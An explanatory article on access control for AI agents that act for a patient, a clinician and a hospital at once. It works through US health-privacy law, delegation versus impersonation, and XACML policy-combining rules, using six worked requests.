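# Authorizing AI agents that act for several principals with conflicting permissions

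## Agents, principals and permissions

Authorization is the part of computer security that determines who may do what. In most software, one person logs in and the program lets her do whatever her account allows. An AI agent, which carries out actions as well as answering questions, can work for several people or organizations at once, and they may not all allow the same things. For example, a patient, her clinician and the hospital may all send requests to an agent that arranges care after a hospital appointment. Each controls something the agent needs, and each can refuse what another has allowed. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent does when this happens, and someone else may later have to judge whether that decision was good.

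Software engineering and law already provide parts of an answer. Engineers have access rules and credentials that limit access. Health-privacy law gives patients and hospitals particular rights over records, and the law of agency governs when one person's act binds another. Most of this predates AI agents, and engineers and lawyers sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

### The basic terms

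A *principal* is a person or organization on whose authority an agent may act. The patient, the clinician and the hospital are all principals of the follow-up agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the "unit of accountability". Technical writers often use the word more broadly. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) count agents and services as principals alongside users. One advantage of keeping the word for people and organizations is that they are the parties anyone can hold to account when something goes wrong.

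An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools on behalf of one or more principals. Tools are functions that let the system read a file, send a message or change an entry in a database. The follow-up agent, for instance, looks through the clinic's calendar, picks a free slot and books it.

*Authentication* establishes who a party is, and *authorization* determines whether that party may perform a given action. The patient authenticates herself when she signs in to the hospital's portal with a password and a code. The portal makes an authorization decision when it refuses to show her another patient's notes. An agent adds a second party to identify. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) separates the check on the agent software from the check on the human user. South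 adds that the system must also capture the user's intention to hand over particular permissions. Neither check settles a disagreement among the three principals, who can all be who they claim to be and still give different answers.

A *permission* is a rule that allows a specific operation on a specific resource, such as letting a particular clinician read a particular patient's visit notes. *Authority* is everything a party is able and entitled to bring about through the permissions it holds. A clinician who may read the notes and may also write to colleagues about the patient's care has the authority to tell a colleague what the notes contain. But permissions do not always combine this way. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, so a system has to check reading and sending separately. They also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke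 from the actions it may take. A hospital's agent may have a working function for writing to insurers but no permission to use it for a particular patient.

In hospitals, an agent can have far more access than it needs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps clinicians with documentation. The connectors that link such an agent to the record system typically grant broad access, but an agent summarizing one patient's cardiology history needs only her relevant records. Removing the extra information from the agent's answer afterwards does not satisfy the minimum-necessary principle, the health privacy rule that access should go no further than the task requires, because the agent has already seen the material.

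### Delegation and impersonation

A principal can let an agent act through delegation or impersonation. In *delegation*, the principal gives the agent part of their authority, and the agent keeps its own identity. For example, the clinician allows the agent to book appointments for her patients, and the calendar shows that the agent made the booking on her behalf. In *impersonation*, the agent acts under the principal's identity, so others cannot tell the two apart. If the clinician lets the agent use her login, the calendar shows that she made the booking herself.

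*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one credential for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When A impersonates B, a service that receives the credential cannot distinguish A from B. Under delegation, the service can see that it is dealing with A, acting as B's representative.

Red Hat, a software company, explains that developers let agents impersonate users because passing the user's own credential to the agent is the easiest thing to build. The agent then inherits every permission the user has, as does an attacker who takes over the agent, and if the agent calls other agents, the record shows only the user's name. The first two problems come more from careless impersonation than from impersonation itself, since Jones and colleagues allow for a version limited in scope, in time or to a single use. Narrowing the credential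 does not fix the third, because a service that receives only the clinician's name cannot record that an agent did the work.

When South wrote in October 2025, services often logged an agent's call in the same way as an action by the user. With one principal, nobody can tell from such a log which acts were the user's own and which were her software's. The problem is worse with three principals. If the patient asks for something and the agent carries it out under the clinician's login, the log records the act as the clinician's, although she neither performed nor requested it, and does not mention the patient.

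Delegation also makes it easier to narrow what the agent can do. In a Red Hat demonstration, an agent acting for a user has only the permissions that both of them hold. When a user with access to finance and administration documents delegates to an agent cleared for finance and engineering, the agent can open only the finance and public documents. The user can open three of the demonstration's five documents directly but only two through the agent. Each request in that design is made for one user, though, so a hospital agent with three principals needs a further rule for whose permissions count.

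### One user per session

Ordinary software is built around a single user. When someone signs in, the program opens a session in her name and checks every operation against her permissions until she signs out. The operations are also predictable, because a programmer has already decided what a click on "book appointment" does. South treats such clicks, completed forms and menu choices as a clear and auditable grant of intent.

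An agent receives a looser instruction. The patient might write, "Please sort out my follow-up and make sure my insurance has what it needs." She has named a goal, and the agent decides which requests to make. It could read the visit notes, book an appointment and write a summary for the insurer. It could also check her coverage first and find that the insurer needs nothing. Zhou and Zhang observe that different paths to the same goal may use different resources and have different effects outside the system, and that permission for one path does not necessarily cover another. A finished task is therefore poor evidence of proper authorization, since the patient may have her appointment even if the agent sent information it had no permission to send.

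The agent also bases its decisions partly on untrusted material. In conventional systems, the code fixes the order of operations and keeps it separate from the data. An agent chooses its next step from a text that mixes its principals' instructions with whatever it has just read, such as a referral letter or a web page. Such a document can properly supply a fact, such as the clinic's new telephone number, but supplying it does not give the document's author the power to permit a disclosure.

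*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes traditional authorization as resting on "fixed principals, explicit requests, and static scopes", where a scope is a label for the kinds of access a user has granted. The patient's message already lacks explicit requests. The party that acts can also change between steps. A human may take one step, her agent may take another, and that agent may start a second agent that takes a third. Each step may involve a different permission system, since the calendar and the record archive may not share one.

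An agent that holds several people's access at once can also reveal to one person what only another may see. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. She may see salary data, but most members of the channel may not. Because the agent works under her permissions, a question from anyone in the channel can lead it to reveal a salary. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account, was designed for software acting for one person with a subset of that person's permissions. In October 2025, South found no popular protocol that supported shared agents. Official guidance is also unfinished. NCCoE, a US government cybersecurity centre, still lists its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as soliciting comments.

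The language models inside agents are also built around a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this to the format of the training data. A typical chat has one role for the operator's standing instructions, one for the user and one for the model's replies. When several people write, the usual interfaces put all their messages into the one user role, with each sender's name added as text, so a clinician's instruction and a patient's reach the model in the same role. Training on human feedback then usually reduces everyone's preferences to a single score. Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, start from the same mismatch and conclude that ordinary code outside the model should enforce who is authorized and whose instructions come first. A model can learn to keep track of names in a text, but nothing in the structure of the conversation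 prevents it from confusing its users.

Yang and colleagues also put the change into mathematical terms. With one principal, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest utility $u(a)$. With $N$ principals the problem becomes, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{F}$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how well the action serves principal $i$, $w_i$ is the priority that principal receives, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions that the policy allows. The formula separates preferences from permissions, so an action that displeases one principal can still have the highest total, but no total is high enough to permit an action outside $\mathcal{F}$. Yang and colleagues take the policy as given. For anyone authorizing a hospital agent, most of the work is defining $\mathcal{F}$ when each of three principals would define it differently.

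### Six requests to a hospital agent

In an invented example, one follow-up agent serves a patient, her clinician and the hospital, and six requests come up in the weeks after an appointment. For each request, each principal answers "permit" or "deny", or has no authority to decide.

| | Request | Clinician | Patient | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the visit notes | permit | permit | permit |
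| 2 | Let the clinician read notes held by a separate substance-use treatment programme | permit | deny | permit |
| 3 | Book a follow-up | permit | permit | permit |
| 4 | Change a drug order | permit | no say | permit |
| 5 | Send the insurer a summary of a visit the patient paid for in full herself | no say | deny | permit |
| 6 | Send the patient's record to an app she chose | no say | permit | deny |

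A permit or denial in the table records only that principal's answer. Whether it binds the other two principals depends on law and the hospital's policy. "No say" is different from refusal, and software that cannot express it will make errors. If the program treats a missing answer as a denial, request 4 fails because the patient did not approve a decision that was not hers to make. If it treats a missing answer as consent, the clinician appears to have approved requests 5 and 6.

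The patient refuses requests 2 and 5, and the hospital refuses request 6, so a rule that the patient always decides and a rule that the hospital always decides give opposite results on all three. Nobody refuses request 4, but it is hazardous because the patient can write to the agent and ask for a lower dose, and the agent has the clinician's permission to change the order. Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone gets it to use another party's authority in this way.

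The single agent is a simplification of current products. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, presents separate assistants for patients, clinicians, and billing and operations. Separate assistants keep some of these permissions apart, but Epic is connecting its software to other companies' systems. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets its assistants, and custom agents built by health organizations, act in other companies' applications. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its own software in 2027, although the company has not specified which functions they will be able to access.

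At the same event, Seth Howard, an Epic executive, told critics that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information. That works as long as the patient and the health system agree, but in request 6 they disagree.

The case therefore raises two questions: what the agent may do when its three principals differ, and whose authority its action carries. The second question remains even when the principals agree. All three permit the follow-up in request 3, and the agent could book it on behalf of the patient, the clinician or the hospital. The calendar entry might look the same each time, but if the appointment turns out to be wrong, somebody will want to know on whose authority it was booked.

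## Establishing what the patient, the clinician and the hospital may each authorize

Each principal has answered all six requests, but the answers do not all have the same force. The hospital controls its own calendar and can refuse to connect an app to it, but it may be breaking the law if it refuses to send a patient her own record. Whoever authorizes the agent therefore has to trace each permission or refusal to its source before deciding how to handle the conflicts.

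### Sources of authority

A clinician may change a drug order because a state has licensed her to prescribe and the hospital has granted her privileges to practise there. A scheduler may book appointments because that is her job, and she loses the permission when she moves to another department. The hospital decides which software connects to its record system because it runs the system. Federal law gives the patient a right to a copy of her record. A substance-use treatment programme may share its notes about her if she has signed a consent.

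The source of a permission determines who can grant or end it. A hospital manager can remove a scheduler's access but cannot remove a patient's right to her record. The manager also cannot make the scheduler a prescriber by changing the scheduler's settings, even if the software would then accept the scheduler's orders. A list of accounts and permissions rarely shows these limits, because the scheduler's entry looks much like the patient's. It helps to record beside each entry where the permission comes from and what would end it, such as a lapsed licence or withdrawn consent.

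In the United States, much of the law on health records is in the Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule applies to "covered entities" and their "business associates", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Covered entities are health plans, most providers, and the clearinghouses that process claims. Business associates are the contractors that handle patient information for them.

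HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* distinguishes disclosures that the rule permits from those that the patient must authorize. A hospital may generally share a record for treatment, payment or its own operations without asking the patient, but it usually doesn't have to. It needs her written authorization to give the record to her employer. It must give the patient herself access to the record. When someone tells an engineer that "HIPAA allows it," this often means only that the hospital may choose whether to share the record.

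State law can be stricter. For example, New Mexico requires patient consent for electronic record disclosures, according to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026). A hospital group that operates in several states may therefore need different rules for the same agent.

### The patient's copy of her record

In request 6, the patient wants the hospital to send her record to an app and the hospital refuses. Section 164.524 of the Privacy Rule gives her the right to inspect and copy the records that the hospital uses to make decisions about her, including billing records. The right does not cover psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record, and the hospital has few other grounds for refusal. For example, it may refuse if a licensed professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The patient can then ask for a second professional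 to review that judgement.

HHS guidance lets a hospital refuse a connection that would put its own systems at unacceptable risk, but general distrust of an app is not a ground for refusal. The person configuring the agent therefore needs to know the reason for any refusal.

HHS published a major revision of the Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026. It takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to the US Government Accountability Office's notice *Department of Health and Human Services*, and hospitals then have another 180 days to comply. They will have to answer an access request within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible extension of up to 30 days (Pennic 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They will also have to provide access through a portal or app free of charge. The revision forbids identity checks that impede access when a less burdensome check is practicable,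 according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investor newsletter. Otherwise, a hospital could obstruct a patient's agent by demanding proof of identity that only a person at a desk could give.

Under the final rule, a patient's own right of access also includes receiving electronic information through a personal health app, provided the hospital can produce it in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026). Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well Connected Health, calls this a "first party request". A patient can also direct the hospital to send a copy to somebody else, but a court decision, *Ciox Health v. Azar*, limited that right, and in July 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) anticipated that HHS would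 write the limit into the rule. The limit could affect request 6 if an app counted as a third party.

Hospitals should not take the 2027 dates as permission to refuse apps until then, because they already had to provide electronic records in the form the patient asked for if they could readily do so. NCVHS (2026), a federal advisory committee on health data, described the proposed version of the app provision as a clarification.

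The right of access covers only information. It does not entitle the patient's app to book an appointment or change an entry in the hospital's system, and the hospital can refuse those requests on its own authority. This limit will matter more as the connections improve. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC, the HHS office for health information technology, says it wants future standard connections to "move beyond read-only interactions".

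The final version of HHS's HTI-5 rule contains no clear statement about AI agents. Federal law prohibits *information blocking*, which covers practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The December 2025 proposal for HTI-5 would have named autonomous AI systems in the definitions behind this prohibition, making it harder for a hospital to argue that a request from a patient's agent deserves less weight than one from the patient. But Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reports that HHS postponed the information-blocking proposals. The final rule amends Parts 170 and 172 of the federal health regulations, but not Part 171, which contains the information-blocking definitions.

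Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* mentions HTI-6, a planned rule on software connections and information blocking that may revisit the issue. The existing definition of "access" covers the means of making information available and does not limit them to human use. A hospital that turned away an agent merely because it was an agent could still face a complaint, but the patient would have to rely on that general wording.

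### What the patient can forbid

The patient's refusal in request 5 rests on section 164.522. A patient may ask a hospital to restrict how it uses or discloses her information, and the hospital can usually decline. But it must agree if she asks it not to tell her health plan about a service that she, or someone other than the plan, has paid for in full. This duty covers only disclosures for payment or health care operations that no other law requires. Where it applies, the patient's refusal overrides the hospital's willingness to send the insurer a summary.

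The patient has to ask for the restriction, since payment alone does not create it. An agent should therefore not treat a paid invoice as a sign that she wants secrecy. It also should not conclude that she never asked just because the billing system shows no restriction, since she may have told a receptionist who recorded it in a different system.

The insurer may agree to pay for the follow-up appointment only after seeing evidence from the visit that the patient paid for herself. According to HHS's commentary on a 2013 revision of the rule, unless the patient also pays for the follow-up and requests a restriction on it, the hospital may send the insurer the earlier information it needs to show that the follow-up was medically necessary. The patient who wrote "make sure my insurance has what it needs" could unknowingly lose the secrecy she gained by paying for the first visit. A well-designed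 agent would warn her before booking, while she can still decide to pay for the follow-up too.

Request 2 concerns notes from a substance-use treatment programme. If the programme receives federal assistance, which includes many indirect forms of support, its records fall under stricter regulations, 42 CFR Part 2. The programme then generally needs the patient's written consent to disclose the notes to the clinician, except in cases such as a medical emergency. The clinician's need for the notes and the hospital's approval do not substitute for that consent.

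An earlier consent may also be relevant, even if the patient now refuses. Since HHS revised Part 2 in 2024, a patient can sign one consent that covers all future uses for treatment, payment and health care operations. If she signed such a form on her first day at the programme, somebody has to establish whether she has since withdrawn it. A hospital that has already received the records under that consent may generally share them under the ordinary HIPAA rules, although special limits remain on using them in legal proceedings against her. Groom Law Group's *Health Plan To Do List* notes that privacy notices had to describe the protection of these records by February 16, 2026, so patients may now ask about it more often.

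The agent therefore has to check where a note came from and which consent accompanied it. Searching for sensitive words would not be enough. If the patient mentions her drinking at an ordinary appointment, Part 2 does not usually cover the clinician's note about it, but it may cover a routine administrative letter from the treatment programme because the letter identifies her as a patient there.

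### What the clinician and the hospital can allow

Nobody objects to request 1, reading the visit notes, but under the minimum-necessary rule the hospital must still decide how much the agent can read. The rule exempts disclosures to a provider for treatment but not the hospital's internal uses, although engineers sometimes take the exemption to mean that treatment software can see everything. Section 164.514 requires the hospital to identify which members of its workforce need access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions. For an agent preparing a follow-up, those categories might be the recent visit notes and the medication list.

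Some of these limits are changing. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the revised Privacy Rule to include a new minimum-necessary exception for disclosures involving health plans that coordinate care, so a hospital should check any policy it wrote before November 2026 against the published rule. Gayed also reports a new permission to disclose information to social services agencies, community organizations and home-care providers without the patient's authorization when they coordinate that patient's care. The hospital could use this permission to let the agent arrange help at home. It could also require the agent to ask the patient first, because the provision allows disclosure but does not mandate it.

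Request 3, booking the follow-up, is mostly an administrative matter. The hospital controls the calendar and can authorize the agent to fill empty slots. The clinician may have a say over her own hours, but only if hospital policy gives her one. The patient decides whether to attend.

The authority for request 4, the change to a drug order, comes from the clinician's licence and her privileges at the hospital. Controlled drugs also require a federal registration. The hospital can add conditions, such as a pharmacist's review, but it cannot authorize an unlicensed person to prescribe. The patient cannot rewrite the order, but she can refuse to take the drug. An agent that receives such a refusal should pass it to the clinician rather than edit the order.

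| | Request | What settles it | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the visit notes | Permission to use records for care, and the role the hospital has defined | Allowed, up to what the task needs |
| 2 | Let the clinician read the treatment programme's notes | The patient's written consent | Forbidden without it, apart from narrow exceptions |
| 3 | Book a follow-up | The hospital's control of the calendar and the patient's agreement | Allowed |
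| 4 | Change a drug order | The clinician's licence and privileges | Allowed only on a prescriber's decision |
| 5 | Send the insurer a summary of the self-paid visit | The patient's right to a restriction | Forbidden once she has requested the restriction, unless another law requires disclosure |
| 6 | Send the record to the patient's app | The patient's right of access | Required, unless a specific ground for refusal applies |

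The patient prevails on all three requests where the principals openly disagree, but for a different reason each time. Patients don't prevail as a general rule. For example, the hospital could ordinarily decline if she asked it to hide the visit notes from a consultant treating her.

### Whom the agent's supplier works for

The legal position of the company that provides the agent depends on whom it serves. If the hospital hires the company to run an agent that handles patient information, the company is a business associate. It needs a contract that sets out how it may use the information, and it generally cannot use it in ways that would be unlawful for the hospital. The same duties extend to subcontractors. If the agent sends visit notes to a language model hosted by another company, that company ordinarily needs an agreement too.

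Different rules apply to an app that the patient chooses for herself. According to Pennic, the revised Privacy Rule defines a personal health application as a consumer-directed app that covered entities and business associates do not manage. Once the hospital has sent the record to such an app, HIPAA generally no longer protects that copy, though other laws may. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has a rule on breaches of health data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* explains that the agency revised its definitions to clarify that the rule covers developers of health apps. But the rule's duty to notify people of a breach is much narrower than HIPAA's limits on use and disclosure.

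Health Data Management also points out that one company can sell both kinds of product. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the company's name on a request which rules apply. It has to find out whether the software is acting for the patient or for an organization in that transaction.

The follow-up agent in the example takes requests from all three principals, but if the hospital bought it, its supplier is the hospital's contractor. The patient's instructions then go to a company whose contract is with the hospital, and her ability to type into the agent does not make it a personal health application. The hospital should tell her this plainly, since she may think of the agent as her assistant. Who must pay for the agent's mistakes is a separate question.

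UK law makes a similar distinction between a *processor*, which handles data on an organization's instructions, and a *controller*, which decides why and how to use it. A hospital's contractor would usually be a processor, and the company behind a patient's chosen app would usually be a controller. The patient's rights differ more from those in American law. She can request a copy of her record, which the hospital must normally provide within a month. She also has a separate right to have data sent directly to another company, but only when the organization's legal basis for using the data is her consent or a contract. National Health Service hospitals usually rely on their public duties instead. A UK version of request 6 would therefore rest mainly on the right to a copy, so a developer could not simply reuse the American rule.

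### Parents and teenagers

Section 164.502(g) of the Privacy Rule generally requires a hospital to treat a patient's *personal representative* as the patient. A personal representative is someone the law allows to make health care decisions for the patient, and a child's representative is normally a parent. The representative's rights extend only to information relevant to that role. A clinician who reasonably suspects abuse can decline to recognize the representative if doing so is in the patient's best interests.

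Authority is harder to establish for adolescents because a parent can be the representative for one service and not for another. The parent generally isn't the representative when the minor can lawfully consent to the service on their own and has done so, when a court has given the consent, or when the parent has agreed that the minor and the clinician may keep the matter confidential. State law then determines whether the parent may see the information. If state law doesn't cover the question, a licensed professional may decide.

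Suppose the patient in the example is fifteen and her mother arranges her care. The mother may be entitled to read the notes of an asthma appointment but not those of a visit about contraception a week later. A single "parent" setting in the software cannot represent this difference. The mother's access can also change with a birthday, a move to another state or a new law. CCSB reports that Alabama raised its age of medical consent from 14 to 16, so a rule written for fifteen-year-olds there may now be wrong.

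Part 2 sometimes requires consent from two people. If state law requires a parent's consent to a minor's substance-use treatment, both the minor and the parent must consent to disclosure of the programme's records, so an agent handling request 2 would have to wait for both signatures. If state law lets the minor obtain treatment alone, only she can consent to the disclosure.

These rules assume that the hospital knows who is asking, but often it does not. In *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*, Ip and colleagues (2021) analysed messages from teenagers' accounts at three children's hospitals to find those that a guardian had written. They estimated that guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages. The method could not detect parents who logged in only to read. Even the detected cases are a serious problem for an agent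 that treats a successful login as proof that it is talking to the teenager.

The obvious remedy is to give parents their own accounts with a limited view, and the agent must have the same limits. Otherwise, the portal may hide the contraception visit from the mother while the agent reveals it by offering to renew the prescription. Hiding too much is also a problem, since the parent of a seriously ill fifteen-year-old may need to manage a dozen drugs and appointments. If a service's status is unclear, the agent should withhold information about it and ask a clinician, without telling the parent that there is something confidential.

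### Clinician approval and patient authorization

Many designs have an agent stop and ask a human before a risky step, but it matters which human it asks. If the clinician approves the insurer's summary in request 5, she confirms that it is accurate, but she has no power to lift the patient's restriction. If the patient presses "approve" in request 4, she may sincerely want a lower dose, but she has not made a prescribing decision.

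This is a triadic delegation, in which a patient and a clinician each give the same agent part of their own authority, and neither can delegate the other's. The agent should therefore record what each person approved. "Clinician approved" is too vague if it could mean that the text is correct, that the treatment is appropriate or that the hospital may disclose the record.

The law seldom requires a system to ask both the patient and the clinician, so asking the right person once is usually enough. Asking both about everything could produce so many prompts that they stop reading them. The hospital can let the clinician read the visit notes without a new authorization from the patient, and the patient can obtain her record without the clinician's approval. Of the six requests, only the drug change comes close to needing both, since the clinician must order it and the patient can refuse the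 treatment.

### One shared agent or one for each principal

A hospital could avoid some of these difficulties by giving each principal a separate agent, like Epic's assistants Emmie (for patients), Art (for clinicians) and Penny (for billing). If the patient's assistant has no permission to change drug orders, the patient cannot use it to exercise the clinician's prescribing authority. Disagreements also become easier to see, because the patient's assistant has to send a request to the clinician's side, where someone can refuse it. A shared agent might resolve the disagreement without anyone noticing.

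A shared agent is better at coordination because it can book a follow-up using the clinician's hours, the patient's commitments and the terms of her insurance together. Separate agents have to exchange this information, and each exchange can fail or disclose too much. For instance, the patient might tell her assistant not to inform the insurer about the self-paid visit. If that instruction never reaches the billing assistant, it may send the summary anyway. A shared agent would at least have the instruction when it handled the billing.

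Separate assistants are also less independent than they appear if the hospital provides all of them. The patient's assistant still comes from the hospital's contractor, which is awkward when she wants to challenge the hospital's refusal in request 6. An app she chose herself would have a clearer duty to her and could work across institutions. Valdes described managing more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease, and no single hospital's assistant would solve that problem. However, the record would have weaker privacy protection once it left the hospital, and the app might be able to read the record but not act on it.

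For the six requests, the case for separate agents is strongest where one principal could gain from another's permissions. Drug orders should stay with an agent that only clinicians can instruct, and a patient in dispute with the hospital should be able to use software that does not work for the hospital. A shared agent can reasonably book appointments. A hospital that prefers one agent for everything can still keep each principal's permissions separate inside it and make only the relevant ones available for each request, but it then has to write rules for deciding which are relevant.

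## Writing access rules and resolving conflicts between them

Once a hospital knows who may decide each matter, it has to express that in a form software can check. Policies usually start as ordinary sentences, such as "only staff who are treating a patient may read her notes". A program cannot apply that sentence until somebody defines "staff", "treating" and "notes" in terms of data the hospital holds. The hospital also has to decide what the program does when two policies give different answers to the same request.

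### Attribute-based access control

In *attribute-based access control* (ABAC), software decides each access request by comparing facts about it with a written policy. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes the method for US federal agencies. Each fact, called an attribute, has a name and a value, such as "department: cardiology". In one of the guide's examples, every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse practitioner joins, the hospital records her job and department and doesn't have to edit the rule.

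XACML is a standard language for writing such policies, published by the standards body OASIS. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) uses four kinds of attribute. Subject attributes describe whoever is asking, resource attributes describe what they want to use, action attributes describe the operation, and environment attributes describe circumstances such as the time. (Hu and colleagues treat the operation as a fixed value without attributes of its own, which rarely changes the resulting rule.) In request 5, the hospital wants to send the insurer a summary of a visit that the patient paid for herself. The subject is an agent working for the billing office, and the action is sending. The resource is the summary, whose attributes include who paid for the visit and whether the patient asked for a restriction. Today's date is an environment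 attribute.

One component decides whether a request is allowed, and another enforces the decision. When the agent tries to send the summary, a *policy enforcement point* in front of the hospital's outgoing mail service holds the request and queries a *policy decision point*. The decision point finds the policies that apply, looks up any attributes it lacks, such as the payment record, and returns a decision. The enforcement point then sends the summary or blocks it. This works only if the agent has no other route to the mail service. Because the decision point is outside the language model, a persuasive message to the agent does not change the policy.

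A decision can carry duties, which OASIS calls *obligations*. In one of its sample policies, a patient's primary care physician may write to the medical part of the record provided that the system emails the patient. An enforcement point must refuse access if it cannot interpret or carry out an obligation. XACML has no standard list of obligations, so policy writers and whoever runs the enforcement point have to agree on what an obligation such as "notify the patient" means.

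Older systems mostly use *role-based access control*, in which an administrator gives each role a set of permissions and assigns people to roles. Hu and colleagues point out that a role is one attribute, and that roles alone work poorly for decisions that depend on several facts. If access depends on a person's job, location and recent privacy training, the hospital may need a separate role for every combination. *Relationship-based access control* bases access on links between people and things. Ibrahim and Li describe it as a graph in which a person gets access if the right chain of links connects her to the resource. It suits the rule about treating staff, because "is treating" is a link between a particular clinician and a particular patient. A hospital can also use that link as one more fact in an attribute-based policy.

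Auditors often need to know who may open a record, and ABAC makes this harder to find out. A list of accounts shows it at once, but with attributes the hospital may have to simulate a request from every person it knows about, according to Hu and colleagues.

### A rule for the insurer's summary

The policy for request 5 could look like this:

```
POLICY: send a visit summary to the insurer

APPLIES WHEN
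    the requester is acting for the hospital
    and the action is "send summary"
    and the recipient is the patient's health plan
    and the purpose is payment or health care operations

IF nobody has confirmed whether the patient asked for a restriction
    CANNOT DECIDE: ask the records office

IF a restriction is in force today
   and someone other than the plan paid for the visit in full
   and no other law requires the disclosure
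    DENY

OTHERWISE
    PERMIT
    DUTY: include only what the stated purpose needs
    DUTY: record the agent, the visit and the recipient
```

In XACML each rule can only permit or deny, so an engineer would split this into several rules inside one policy.

The "cannot decide" branch is easy to leave out. OASIS warns about rules that grant access unless some fact is true. Its example is a policy that lets people in unless they are credit risks. If the credit information is missing, the policy lets a bad risk in. Without its "cannot decide" branch, the insurer policy would have the same weakness, because a program that reads an empty field as "no restriction" would send the summary.

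### Deny and not applicable

Hu and colleagues use the word *metapolicy* for a policy about other policies, including how to settle conflicts between them. OASIS considered a similar need, where a person may write part of the policy for disclosing their information and the organization that holds it may write the rest. XACML joins the parts with a *combining rule*, which turns several answers into one decision.

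A policy can return one of four answers: *permit*, *deny*, *indeterminate* or *not applicable*. *Indeterminate* means that the software could not reach a decision, perhaps because a database was offline. *Not applicable* means that the policy does not cover the request. OASIS gives the example of a company whose only rule lets anyone with a company email address do anything. Bart Simpson, who has a different address, asks to read his own medical record. No rule permits or forbids this, so the answer is "not applicable" and the enforcement point refuses him.

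A "deny" would have been no better for Bart. The difference between "deny" and "not applicable" matters when someone else's policy also returns a decision. In request 4, the patient has no say over the drug order. If her policy returns "not applicable", the combining rule can ignore it, but a "deny" could veto the change.

The software should therefore keep "not applicable" separate while it combines the answers, and turn it into a refusal only at the end, if nobody has permitted the request. Many web servers instead let a request through when no rule matches. OASIS considers this safe only in closed systems where every program writes its requests in exactly the form that the policies expect. On the open web, the same address can be written in several ways, and a request that should be blocked gets through if it uses a form that no rule recognizes.

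### The standard combining rules

Under *deny-overrides*, the result is deny if any policy returns deny. Under *permit-overrides*, the result is permit if any policy returns permit. *First-applicable* checks policies in order and uses the first permit or deny. All three skip policies that do not apply.

Deny-overrides and permit-overrides also handle failures differently. Suppose the clinician asks for the treatment programme's notes in request 2 while the patient consent register is offline. Deny-overrides returns "indeterminate", because the patient's policy might have denied the request. Under permit-overrides, the clinician's permit is sufficient, so the system releases the notes during the outage.

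Permit-overrides can lose duties as well. Suppose the hospital permits an action on condition that the agent notifies the patient, and the clinician permits it without conditions. The decision point can stop at the first permit, so whether the agent must notify the patient may depend on which policy is read first. OASIS offers versions that read policies in a fixed order, which makes the outcome predictable, but the duty is still lost if the clinician's policy comes first.

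XACML also includes a rule called *deny-unless-permit*, which allows a request if any one policy permits it, even if every other policy denies it. Used among the three principals, it would allow all six requests. OASIS recommends it for the top level of a policy, where it guarantees a definite answer. It is safe there if a stricter rule has already combined the principals' answers. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a mathematical definition of XACML because they found that English descriptions in standards are easy to misread. The name *deny-unless-permit* sounds more cautious than the rule is, so anyone choosing a combining rule should read its steps rather than rely on its name.

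### The six requests under each rule

Each rule gives the following results when the hospital applies it to the three principals' answers.

| Combining rule | Allows | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Every principal must permit | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Deny-overrides | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 6 |
| Permit-overrides | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none |
| First-applicable, in the order clinician, patient, hospital | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5 |
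| First-applicable, hospital first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 |
| The party entitled to decide the matter decides it | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 5 |

If every principal must permit a request, the agent can only read the visit notes and book the follow-up. The drug order is refused because the patient never answered. Deny-overrides allows the order because it ignores missing answers, but it still refuses request 6, the patient's request to send her record to an app. The law generally gives her that right, so this seemingly safe default lets the hospital veto a disclosure it usually has to make. Permit-overrides allows too much. It sends the insurer the summary that the patient restricted, and it gives the clinician treatment notes without the patient's consent.

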